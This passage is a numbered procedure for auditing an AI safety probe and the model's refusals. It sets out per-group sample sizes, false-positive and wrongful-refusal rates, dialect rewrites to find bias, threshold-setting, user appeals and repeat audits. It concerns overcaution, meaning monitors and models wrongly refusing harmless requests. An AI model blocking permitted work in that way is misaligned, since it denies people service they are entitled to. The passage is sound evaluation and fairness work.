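2. Collect harmless and harmful requests for each group, preferably from real users who have agreed to it. Reviewers who know the language or profession should label them under the written policy without seeing the model's reply. Each group needs its own sample, with at least 299 independent harmless requests to show that a 1% target holds. A random sample of 1,000 requests would include only about 100 from a group that makes up a tenth of traffic, and even with a true rate of 3.4%, the probe would flag no more than one of those 100 about 14% of the time.

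3. Measure false positives and misses for each group at the threshold in use. Do this for the probe, for the model's own refusals and for the whole system, and include how many wrongful refusals a two-sided monitor releases. If the deployer tests 20 groups at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64% even when no gaps exist, so a surprising result needs a second sample.

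4. Find the cause of any gap by having people rewrite the same requests in another dialect or language. If the scores change, the probe is reacting to the wording. If they don't, the groups probably ask about different subjects, and the deployer should compare them with the same mix of subjects.

5. Retrain the probe first if wording is the cause. Set a separate threshold for a verified role or a deployment when its base rate or costs really differ, and write down the figures behind it. Avoid thresholds based on race or religion.

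6. Tell users when a monitor has blocked them, and let them appeal without first passing an identity check. A person who can apply the policy should decide within a published time, and correct the account's treatment as well as the single request. Successful appeals should go into the retraining data after a second reviewer confirms the label.

7. Audit a random sample of refusals in every group as well, because people who distrust the company or don't write its main language may never appeal. Repeat the measurements after each update to the model, the probe or the policy, since an update can move one group's scores more than another's.
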